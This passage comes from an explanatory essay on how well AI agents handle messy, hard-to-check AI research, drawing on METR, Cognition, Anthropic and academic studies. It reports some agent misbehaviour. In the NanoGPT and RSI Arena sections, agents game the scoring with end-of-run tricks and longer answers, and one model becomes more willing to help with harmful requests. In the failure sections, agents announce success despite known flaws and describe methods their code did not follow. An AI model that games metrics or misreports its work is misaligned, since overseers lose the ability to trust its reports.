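Four months later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt called AI research "pretty verifiable". He argued that developers can build and score training tasks that closely resemble real research, even if the AI later has to do the real research without a score. The April post was about how much research AI can easily check for itself without needing new ideas, so the two judgements don't conflict.

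Greenblatt even thinks AI research has some advantages over mathematics for training models. Partial progress is visible, as mentioned above, and improvements usually add up without interfering with each other. Developers can therefore train a model on separate pieces of research and expect the pieces to resemble the whole.

Patel replied that some discoveries, such as scaling laws, are too far removed from any short test. Scaling laws are the regular patterns in how a model's error falls as its size, training data and computing power grow. Knowing them helped companies train models such as GPT-4. But a training task that rewards a lower error on a small model gives an AI little incentive to work out how size and data should grow together, or to devise the experiments and graphs that would show it. The reward for that work comes much later and may take far more computing power.

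Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. When Patel suggested that such easy discoveries might run out by 2030, Greenblatt agreed this was possible, but still expected later progress to come mainly from complicated infrastructure and good intuitions about experiments. In this view, AI is more likely to lack practical taste than deep insight.

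An idea can be hard to find even if it is easy to explain, so Greenblatt's answer does not fully meet the objection. Once someone has thought of scaling laws, though, they are fairly easy to check. Researchers can fit a curve to a series of small models and see whether it predicts the error of a larger one, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The discovery of scaling laws also made large runs less risky, so work that no short test would have rewarded helped make another messy task easier to check.

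Greenblatt said that the least checkable part of AI research is making decisions about large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. It has to choose which large tests to run before the main one, and pick settings when the evidence is unclear. Both he and Patel described GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, as a disappointment, and Patel pointed out that OpenAI had to try the model to discover this. Greenblatt suggested that AI could reduce the problem by getting better at predicting the results of large runs, or by making the largest models smaller so that there is time to train more of them. The smaller models would be somewhat weaker, but the company would learn faster.

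### Why reasoning models took so long

The two speakers also discussed reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding reasoning that leads to the right answer in mathematics. In hindsight this looks like an ideal project for automated AI researchers that do best on checkable tasks, because a program can mark the answers and a small model is enough to show that the method works. Greenblatt thinks researchers could probably have got interesting results in mathematics even from GPT-3, a model from 2020, if they had trained it well and at a large enough scale.

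Patel asked why, in that case, it took so long. Many researchers were already trying to make models reason in 2022, but the method succeeded only after companies had far more computing power. Greenblatt answered that the training depends on many small technical details, and that researchers would have gone faster if they could have run every experiment immediately and without bugs. Extra computing power helped partly because it can compensate for a flawed implementation or badly chosen settings.

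On this account, reasoning models were hard to develop because it was hard to learn from failed attempts, not because they needed a new concept, as scaling laws did. A good idea with a bug in it can score as badly as a bad idea, so a researcher who tried the method early and saw no improvement had little way of knowing how close it was to working. This weakens Greenblatt's claim that partial progress is usually visible, at least for methods that work only once many details are right.

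It also supports the view that fast, careful engineering can make up for a lack of brilliant ideas. AI that tried hundreds of versions on a small model, with few bugs, might have found a working one years earlier. But this relies on Greenblatt's guess about what GPT-3 could have done. Patel's simpler explanation, that researchers needed more computing power, also fits the history.

### What AI researchers consider hard

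Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered a common set of topics, with room for open discussion. They found seven of the researchers through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

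Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random, so the counts can't show how common a view is among AI researchers generally. The first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and no one else checked them. The study is more useful as a record of the reasons researchers give for their views.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Many thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought the main difficulty was validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student argued that this would be extremely hard to learn, because most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few, and models tend to learn what is typical in their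 data.

If the problem is validation, AI can partly make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas, as long as each test takes few resources. There is also some evidence that AI can judge ideas before testing them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But choosing the better of two ideas is much easier than recognising the rare one that changes the field, which is the skill the doctoral student had in mind.

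Many interviewees also named limits other than skill. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor, however, described much of the work as an enormous search through possible settings and saw nothing to stop AI from doing what a doctoral student does. Company researchers have seen the recent progress up close, but some of the more sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate it.

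The interviews predate the 2026 models, but in June 2026 Anthropic still considered people better than AI at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach is a dead end.

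## How much worse AI does on messy tasks

Messy tasks usually take people longer than clean ones, and AI does worse on long tasks whether or not they are messy. Researchers therefore have to compare tasks of similar length to measure the effect of messiness itself. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and developed a widely used way of measuring task length.

### The time horizon

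Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks, and METR recorded how long their successful attempts took. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

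probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Over that period it doubled roughly every seven months.

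The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI works on it. It also depends on which people are timed doing the task. METR timed professionals who were new to each project, so its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project may need far less time. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

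Factors other than a task's length must also have a large effect on whether AI can do it. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Sixteen signs of a messy task

To see whether messiness was part of the explanation, two contractors and a researcher at METR answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each of the longer tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of times they answered yes. Their questions included these:

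- Does success depend on careful use of something the worker can't easily replace, such as a limited number of guesses?
- Is a fairly weak professional likely to make an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work?
- Do the surroundings keep changing even if the worker does nothing?
- Is it hard to tell whether an effect came from the worker's own actions or from something else?
- Does the worker lack a ready-made way to check an answer along the way?
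- Could a result meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its purpose?
- Does some unusual constraint account for much of the difficulty?

A very large training run would get a yes on several of these.

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of equal length, AI's success rate fell by about 8.1 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. If two tasks both take a person an hour and one has three more of the messy features, AI succeeds on it about 24 points less often. If the same trend held for a research paper, AI's success rate would be 47 to 96 points lower than on a METR task of average messiness and the same length, but there is no data on tasks that messy.

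The researchers chose features that they expected to give current models trouble, so the measured penalty may be too large and may apply less well to later models. A small experiment also shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task harder for an AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of research documents and made it messier by giving the folders and files meaningless names and no longer saying which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's model o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had referred to the "AR report", whereas the file's name contained "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact name, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

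AI succeeded less often on messier tasks, but improved on them about as fast as on cleaner ones. For tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

### A lower level or a slower trend

For an intelligence explosion, the rate of improvement matters more than the size of the gap. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, then about 4.8 years after o1's release, AI would reach tasks that take a person a month. Reaching them would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years longer if each doubling took twice as long.

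If the horizon on messy tasks is always a tenth of the horizon on clean ones, AI reaches every level on messy tasks a fixed time later. This delays the feedback loop but doesn't prevent it. If AI improves more slowly on messy tasks, the delay keeps growing. For example, if the horizon doubles every four months on clean tasks and every eight months on messy ones, the gap grows 64-fold in four years, and AI needs another four years to reach the same level on messy tasks. In Tadepalli's model, slow enough improvement on messy tasks could prevent an explosion.

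The similar trends in METR's data therefore support the view that the loop can run. But even the messier tasks in that comparison were clean compared with research, and METR could score every task against a fixed standard. METR later examined what happens when people judge the work instead.

### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Open-source software projects have maintainers, experienced developers who decide which changes to accept. They may reject a working change because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions.

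METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, close to what would be expected from its time horizon of about an hour. But when METR staff reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, none was ready to merge. All 15 had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as poor documentation or inadequate tests. Even the four that had passed the developers' tests would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each.

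The projects were demanding, the sample was small, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers. In a larger comparison, METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source software with automatic tests for each fix. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

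Some of this reflects disagreement among maintainers. METR slipped in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this, the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Poor code quality was one reason for rejection, but some patches broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem.

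METR doesn't think the gap is a fundamental limit. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

The comparison also gives some evidence that the share of patches maintainers would merge rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests. The estimated difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so it could easily be much smaller. Among only the models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, merge rates appeared to rise faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a slower trend weak. None of the models came from 2026.

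### Unstated requirements

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tested newer models against similar standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would merge a change. In October, the company followed it with *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), which has larger tasks and stricter grading. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

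Many coding benchmarks give the AI exact instructions. Cognition cites an example from another benchmark in which the instructions specify the required speed-up, list the features the program doesn't need and describe the hidden checks. Requests in FrontierCode are less complete, so the AI has to work out from the existing code that it should reuse certain components, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch real bugs. If the request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug occurs in a similar part, a good solution fixes both.

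A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so an average of 45% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45% of the changes. At the launch of FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The six other models in Cognition's comparison of the two versions scored between 18% and 29%.

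All eight models scored much closer together on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, between 44% and 55%. The two leading models lost about 10 points on the new version, and the others lost 19 to 27. This suggests that strong models differ a lot in how well they handle unstated requirements, and that developers can improve this ability. But the new tasks also require changes with 89% more lines of code on average, which may explain part of the drop.

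FrontierCode also shows that experts can turn some messy requirements into checkable ones. For example, once someone has found every instance of a bug, a grader can test whether an AI fixed them all. Each task took 40 hours of expert work, which indicates how much effort this requires.

### Large projects that AI can check for itself

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had earlier expected it to be only about four times longer, and now thought a gap of well over 100 times was plausible. As of March, he estimated that the horizon on the easily checked tasks was between a month and several years.

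The main reason is that the AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work against them. For example, if it has to replace an existing program, it can record what the old program does with many inputs and use these records as tests. Separate AIs can write separate sets of tests, so that one AI's misunderstanding doesn't spoil the whole project. METR can score its tasks automatically, but the AI often has no such check while it works. Kwa and colleagues noted that two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function while checking its behaviour as few times as possible.

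Once an AI can reliably find and fix its own mistakes, a longer project mainly requires more rounds of the same process. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of the time horizon on these tasks to be easier than the last.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people three to 30 years of work. The AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low and it tended to treat the work as finished too early. On a difficult AI research task, which was also easy to check, it made only about a week's progress because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas.

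The 20-fold gap compares very clean work with fairly clean work. Greenblatt's impression was that the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. That would make the horizon on the software projects AI does best 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company work. Most of this difference comes from unexpectedly fast progress on easily checked projects, not from a standstill on everything else. A strong result on a project with a good test suite is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI could take over the rest of the research.

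### METR's latest measurements

By early 2026 METR's original tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the central figure literally. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated their length without timing anyone. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

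In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a constant 20-fold gap is equivalent to a delay of about 16 months.

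The models did much worse on the tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation task matters more here because designing evaluations is part of the research an automated laboratory would have to do.

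A statistical problem makes all comparisons of time horizons harder to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold gap between clean and messy tasks can also represent a small or large difference in ability, depending on where it falls on the scale.

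### Progress that pass-or-fail scores hide

A count of useful evaluations can also stay at zero while the models improve. If one model's designs are hopeless and its successor's are nearly good enough, METR's staff would reject both. Developers who use AI every day can miss the improvement in the same way, because they notice only whether the output is good enough to use.

In August 2026 a researcher tested how much such judgements can hide by giving the same task to 12 OpenAI models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. Each had three attempts to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the experiment, a small neural network, the judge, has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They choose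 each pixel with a search program that explores how the rest of the game might go.

The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met. The number met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. When attempts were judged only on whether the whole experiment worked, the ability seemed to appear suddenly with GPT-5, because almost every earlier attempt had failed. GPT-4 got both the judge and the game wrong. One of o1's three attempts contained a proper search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with the honest one. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

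The experiment also suggests that a task can look impossible to check only because nobody has yet produced a decent attempt. Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others. In 2023 the attempts were so far from correct that a grader would have found almost nothing to reward, but the same list of requirements later separated good attempts from bad ones.

This refutes the idea that repeated failure means no progress, but it doesn't show that AI is making hidden progress on research judgement. Reproducing a published experiment has a known right answer, and an expert can list in advance what a correct program must contain, but nobody can write such a list for an idea that might change the field. The researcher also chose the task knowing that recent models could do it. On another task, the count might have risen for a while and then stopped below a useful level.

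METR's patches give some independent support. The share that maintainers would merge hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But many of Claude Opus 4's failures were less serious, because the code worked and maintainers rejected it only for its quality. The next Anthropic model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on code quality.

### Whether the gap is closing

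Measurements from 2026 conflict on whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up or falling further behind. In April, Greenblatt saw no rapid growth in the twofold to threefold gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work at AI companies. But he thought taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks. He tentatively suggested that taste in areas without much reinforcement learning comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining, he thought, was advancing perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He expected it to speed up in 2026, which could narrow the difference.

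In November, the writer Ramez Naam reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He used data from OpenAI and Google on AI's time horizon in the companies' own work, meaning the length of task it can complete with 80% success. Horizons of the kind METR reports were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

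This gap is far larger than Greenblatt's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Greenblatt discussed 50% success and Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability instead of using METR's measurements. The companies may also be counting how long a task would take their own staff, who know the code well, which would make their figures much shorter than METR's for identical work. In METR's small sample, contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. A difference of that size would reduce Naam's gaps to between two and eight times.

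A difference in timing methods would make the gap look larger, but it can't explain why the gap widened. Four months of data from one company is little to base a trend on, especially when the data are compared with an extrapolation. But they do measure real work in 2026, whereas METR's finding that AI improved at similar rates on messy and clean tasks comes from tasks far cleaner than research, with data ending in May 2025.

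## What happened when AI agents were given open-ended AI research

METR's time horizons come mostly from engineering tasks. Researchers have also given AI agents projects from AI research, ranging from speeding up a training program, which is scored by running time, to writing a conference paper on an unanswered question. The agents did worse on the open questions, but the lack of a score explains only some of their failures.

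### Speeding up a small training run

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. METR (2026) used the contest to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and people would produce the same improvement. The agent would produce more improvement than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

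METR estimated that each 1% improvement by humans took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind the other entries. It then started six models from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 on model calls and chips over five days.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains, as their apparent improvements were random variation and vanished when METR timed their programs again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, comparable to one or two typical human contributions.

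The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of these two models' ideas good enough to accept. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the data, which it made after studying its own timing logs. But the models mostly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. Some changes only exploited the fact that a run ends at a target error, such as freezing part of the network once its error was almost there.

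The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR also included chips in the agents' costs, where they were the largest part, but counted only labour for people. It is more certain that the speed-ups were small. They were much smaller than the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, but people had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours improving the NanoGPT code, so few easy gains were left. An AI company's own training code probably has few easy gains left too.

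### Choosing experiments when there is a score

Newer models have done better on tasks that test the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks to measure research taste, in which the model under test only describes each experiment and interprets the results. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for every participant, human or AI, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

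Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the 20 models and the only one with a clear advantage over the experts. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this ratio has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Claude Opus 5.5's runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

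Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of the final results has improved more slowly. Relative to the best expert's result, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improving taste alone could set off an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%. The new estimate assumes that the trend continues and that taste on these tasks carries over to research at AI companies. The tasks don't test one part of taste, choosing the problem, because someone else has already chosen it.

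Anthropic ran an experiment that gave agents more freedom but still scored their work. The task was to find a method by which a weaker model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the stronger model ended up no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

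The agents designed every experiment, so they can do more than adjust settings. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. As with changes to a large training run, success at small scale did not show whether the idea would be useful.

AI can struggle with research even when the goal is clear. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

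### Turning a raw model into an assistant

A company that wants a useful assistant has no single score to improve. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each try to turn the same raw language model, made by Nvidia, into the strongest model they could. Each agent had six days, up to 1,000 hours of computing time on one chip or the equivalent, and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. They had no target benchmark, but they knew their models would be judged by people and on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen.

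All ten produced working assistants. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the raw model and Nvidia's own assistant across 12 benchmarks. People slightly preferred Nvidia's version in blind comparisons, but the two tied after the researchers adjusted for answer length and formatting.

The agents then received the votes and conversations involving their own models and had three more days to work. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to Nvidia's assistant in the adjusted human ratings, although benchmark scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that agents can use messy feedback from people. But some agents made part of their gains by encouraging longer answers. Nobody had told the agents to consider safety, and one model became much more willing to help with harmful requests.

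The work was also familiar, since all ten agents used publicly available instruction data and similar, well-documented recipes. The trial shows that AI can carry out a long project with a vague goal when the general approach is already known, but it is weaker evidence about research where nobody knows what approach to take.

### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The team asked the researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same problems, to grade the agents' work.

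One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has handled before. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a separate budget for chips, full internet access and several AI reviewers that could comment on its drafts.

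The graders gave the persona paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before seeing the results, most of the researchers' colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

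The problems began when those hypotheses failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours still left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which its grader called a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

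AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. They also left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

The researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The result had most of the same weaknesses, although this agent did test its ideas on real data that had shifted. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it had a promising idea to test at a larger scale.

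These are the most direct results in favour of the objection, but they come from only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Nobody asked a human researcher to answer the questions in six days, so the trial doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the deadline. The agents also had to submit a paper, which gave them a reason to write up a negative result when they might otherwise have admitted that they had failed.

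It is unclear whether an intelligence explosion requires open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open questions and how much on improving known measures. The models they tested are also older than those in the autumn trials, and they plan to test newer ones.

Anthropic's records of everyday work show much better results. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended sessions with the company's staff, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, mainly by whether the user had to correct the work. These sessions include tasks such as finding out why training jobs crash, where the answer may be hard to find but is easy to recognise. A person also sets the goal and can step in.

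### Papers that passed peer review

Two AI systems have had more success with conference reviewers than the agents in the NeurIPS experiment. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 generates ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another large AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Intology's system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of the language research conference ACL, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

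Kirgis and colleagues give these successes little weight, because a developer can generate many papers cheaply and announce only the ones that pass review. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra described four attempts to have AI agents write a machine learning paper with little human help. In one attempt, people defined the area to search and approved the plans, while Gemini 2.5 Pro designed the experiments and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the programs. Three attempts failed during coding or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science, a conference for research done mainly by AI.

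Across the attempts, the agents repeatedly fell back on methods common in their training data, replaced difficult parts of a plan with easier ones, lost track of earlier decisions and announced success despite obvious failures. They also lacked specialist knowledge and designed weak experiments. Most of these agents were less capable than those Kirgis and colleagues tested, which may be why coding problems stopped them more often.

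### Choosing the next experiment

Several studies test research judgement without asking an agent to complete a whole project. Anthropic picked out 129 moments from early 2026 sessions in which its researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems and the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's.

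Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor decision, so the result doesn't mean that the newer model has better judgement than they do. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, but with 129 moments, a rise of 13 percentage points is only about twice its standard error, so its true size is uncertain.

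A harder test is whether a model can tell which of its own ideas are worth pursuing. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language models. Working alone or in teams, the models proposed small experiments in sets of five, ranked the five in each set, and estimated how likely each experiment was to reach a threshold they had chosen. Another AI then tried to run all 415 proposed experiments, and three AI models judged the results.

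The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way other researchers would be unlikely to think of. GPT-6 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of these less obvious experiments, so the ability to propose them varies a good deal between models. Most proposals built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction.

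The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a forecast that gave every experiment the same chance of success. But searching the literature and designing the experiments seems to have done little to improve their forecasts, which were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the short descriptions.

The agents' rankings of their experiments were also unimpressive. Their first choice matched the judges' in 38% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Picking the experiment an agent had written down first worked about as well, and agents tended to write down the obvious ones first. Kanke warns that the rankings had no effect on which experiments ran, so the agents may have put little effort into them. There was also no human comparison, and people may be poor at this too.

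Another study, *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, hid most of the experiments in four AI safety papers and asked seven models to guess them. With 64 guesses each, the models together found all eight hidden findings of one paper but only two of seven for another. Claude Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Five of the seven hidden findings in the hardest paper concerned a single technique. Revealing the first of these findings did not substantially improve the models' chances of guessing the others, so failing to think of the technique doesn't explain the misses. But a wrong guess may describe a good experiment that the researchers didn't choose, so the study is better evidence that some research steps are hard to predict than that the models' plans were poor.

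AI companies have been slow to let agents set research agendas or decide budgets. Kanke cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents for either task.

### What caused the failures

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to classify research agents' mistakes. The researchers gave 100 tasks from seven scientific fields to eight combinations of AI model and agent software. Seventy were open-ended, and the other 30 had a score to improve. An AI judge read the code, records and report from each of the 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs.

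Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the failures. In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, an agent wrote down a critical flaw in its work and then reported the same conclusion anyway. In 72% of runs, the report described methods the code did not follow. Most of these tasks were outside AI research, but Kirgis and colleagues saw the same inability to act on criticism.

If messiness causes a failure, the failure should be rarer on tasks with a clear score than on messy ones. The table compares what researchers observed on each.

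| Failure | With a clear score | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak choice of question or experiment | Many small adjustments to settings (METR) | Mostly obvious next steps (Kanke), or ever narrower hypotheses (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Misreading results | Older models mistook random variation for progress (METR) | Sweeping conclusions from a few small tests (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Staying with a poor approach | More work on parts that were already going well (Fei and colleagues) | Added caveats instead of a new design (Kirgis and colleagues) |
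| Stopping early | Common unless the software told the agent to continue (METR) | More than half of the money for model calls unspent (Kirgis and colleagues) |
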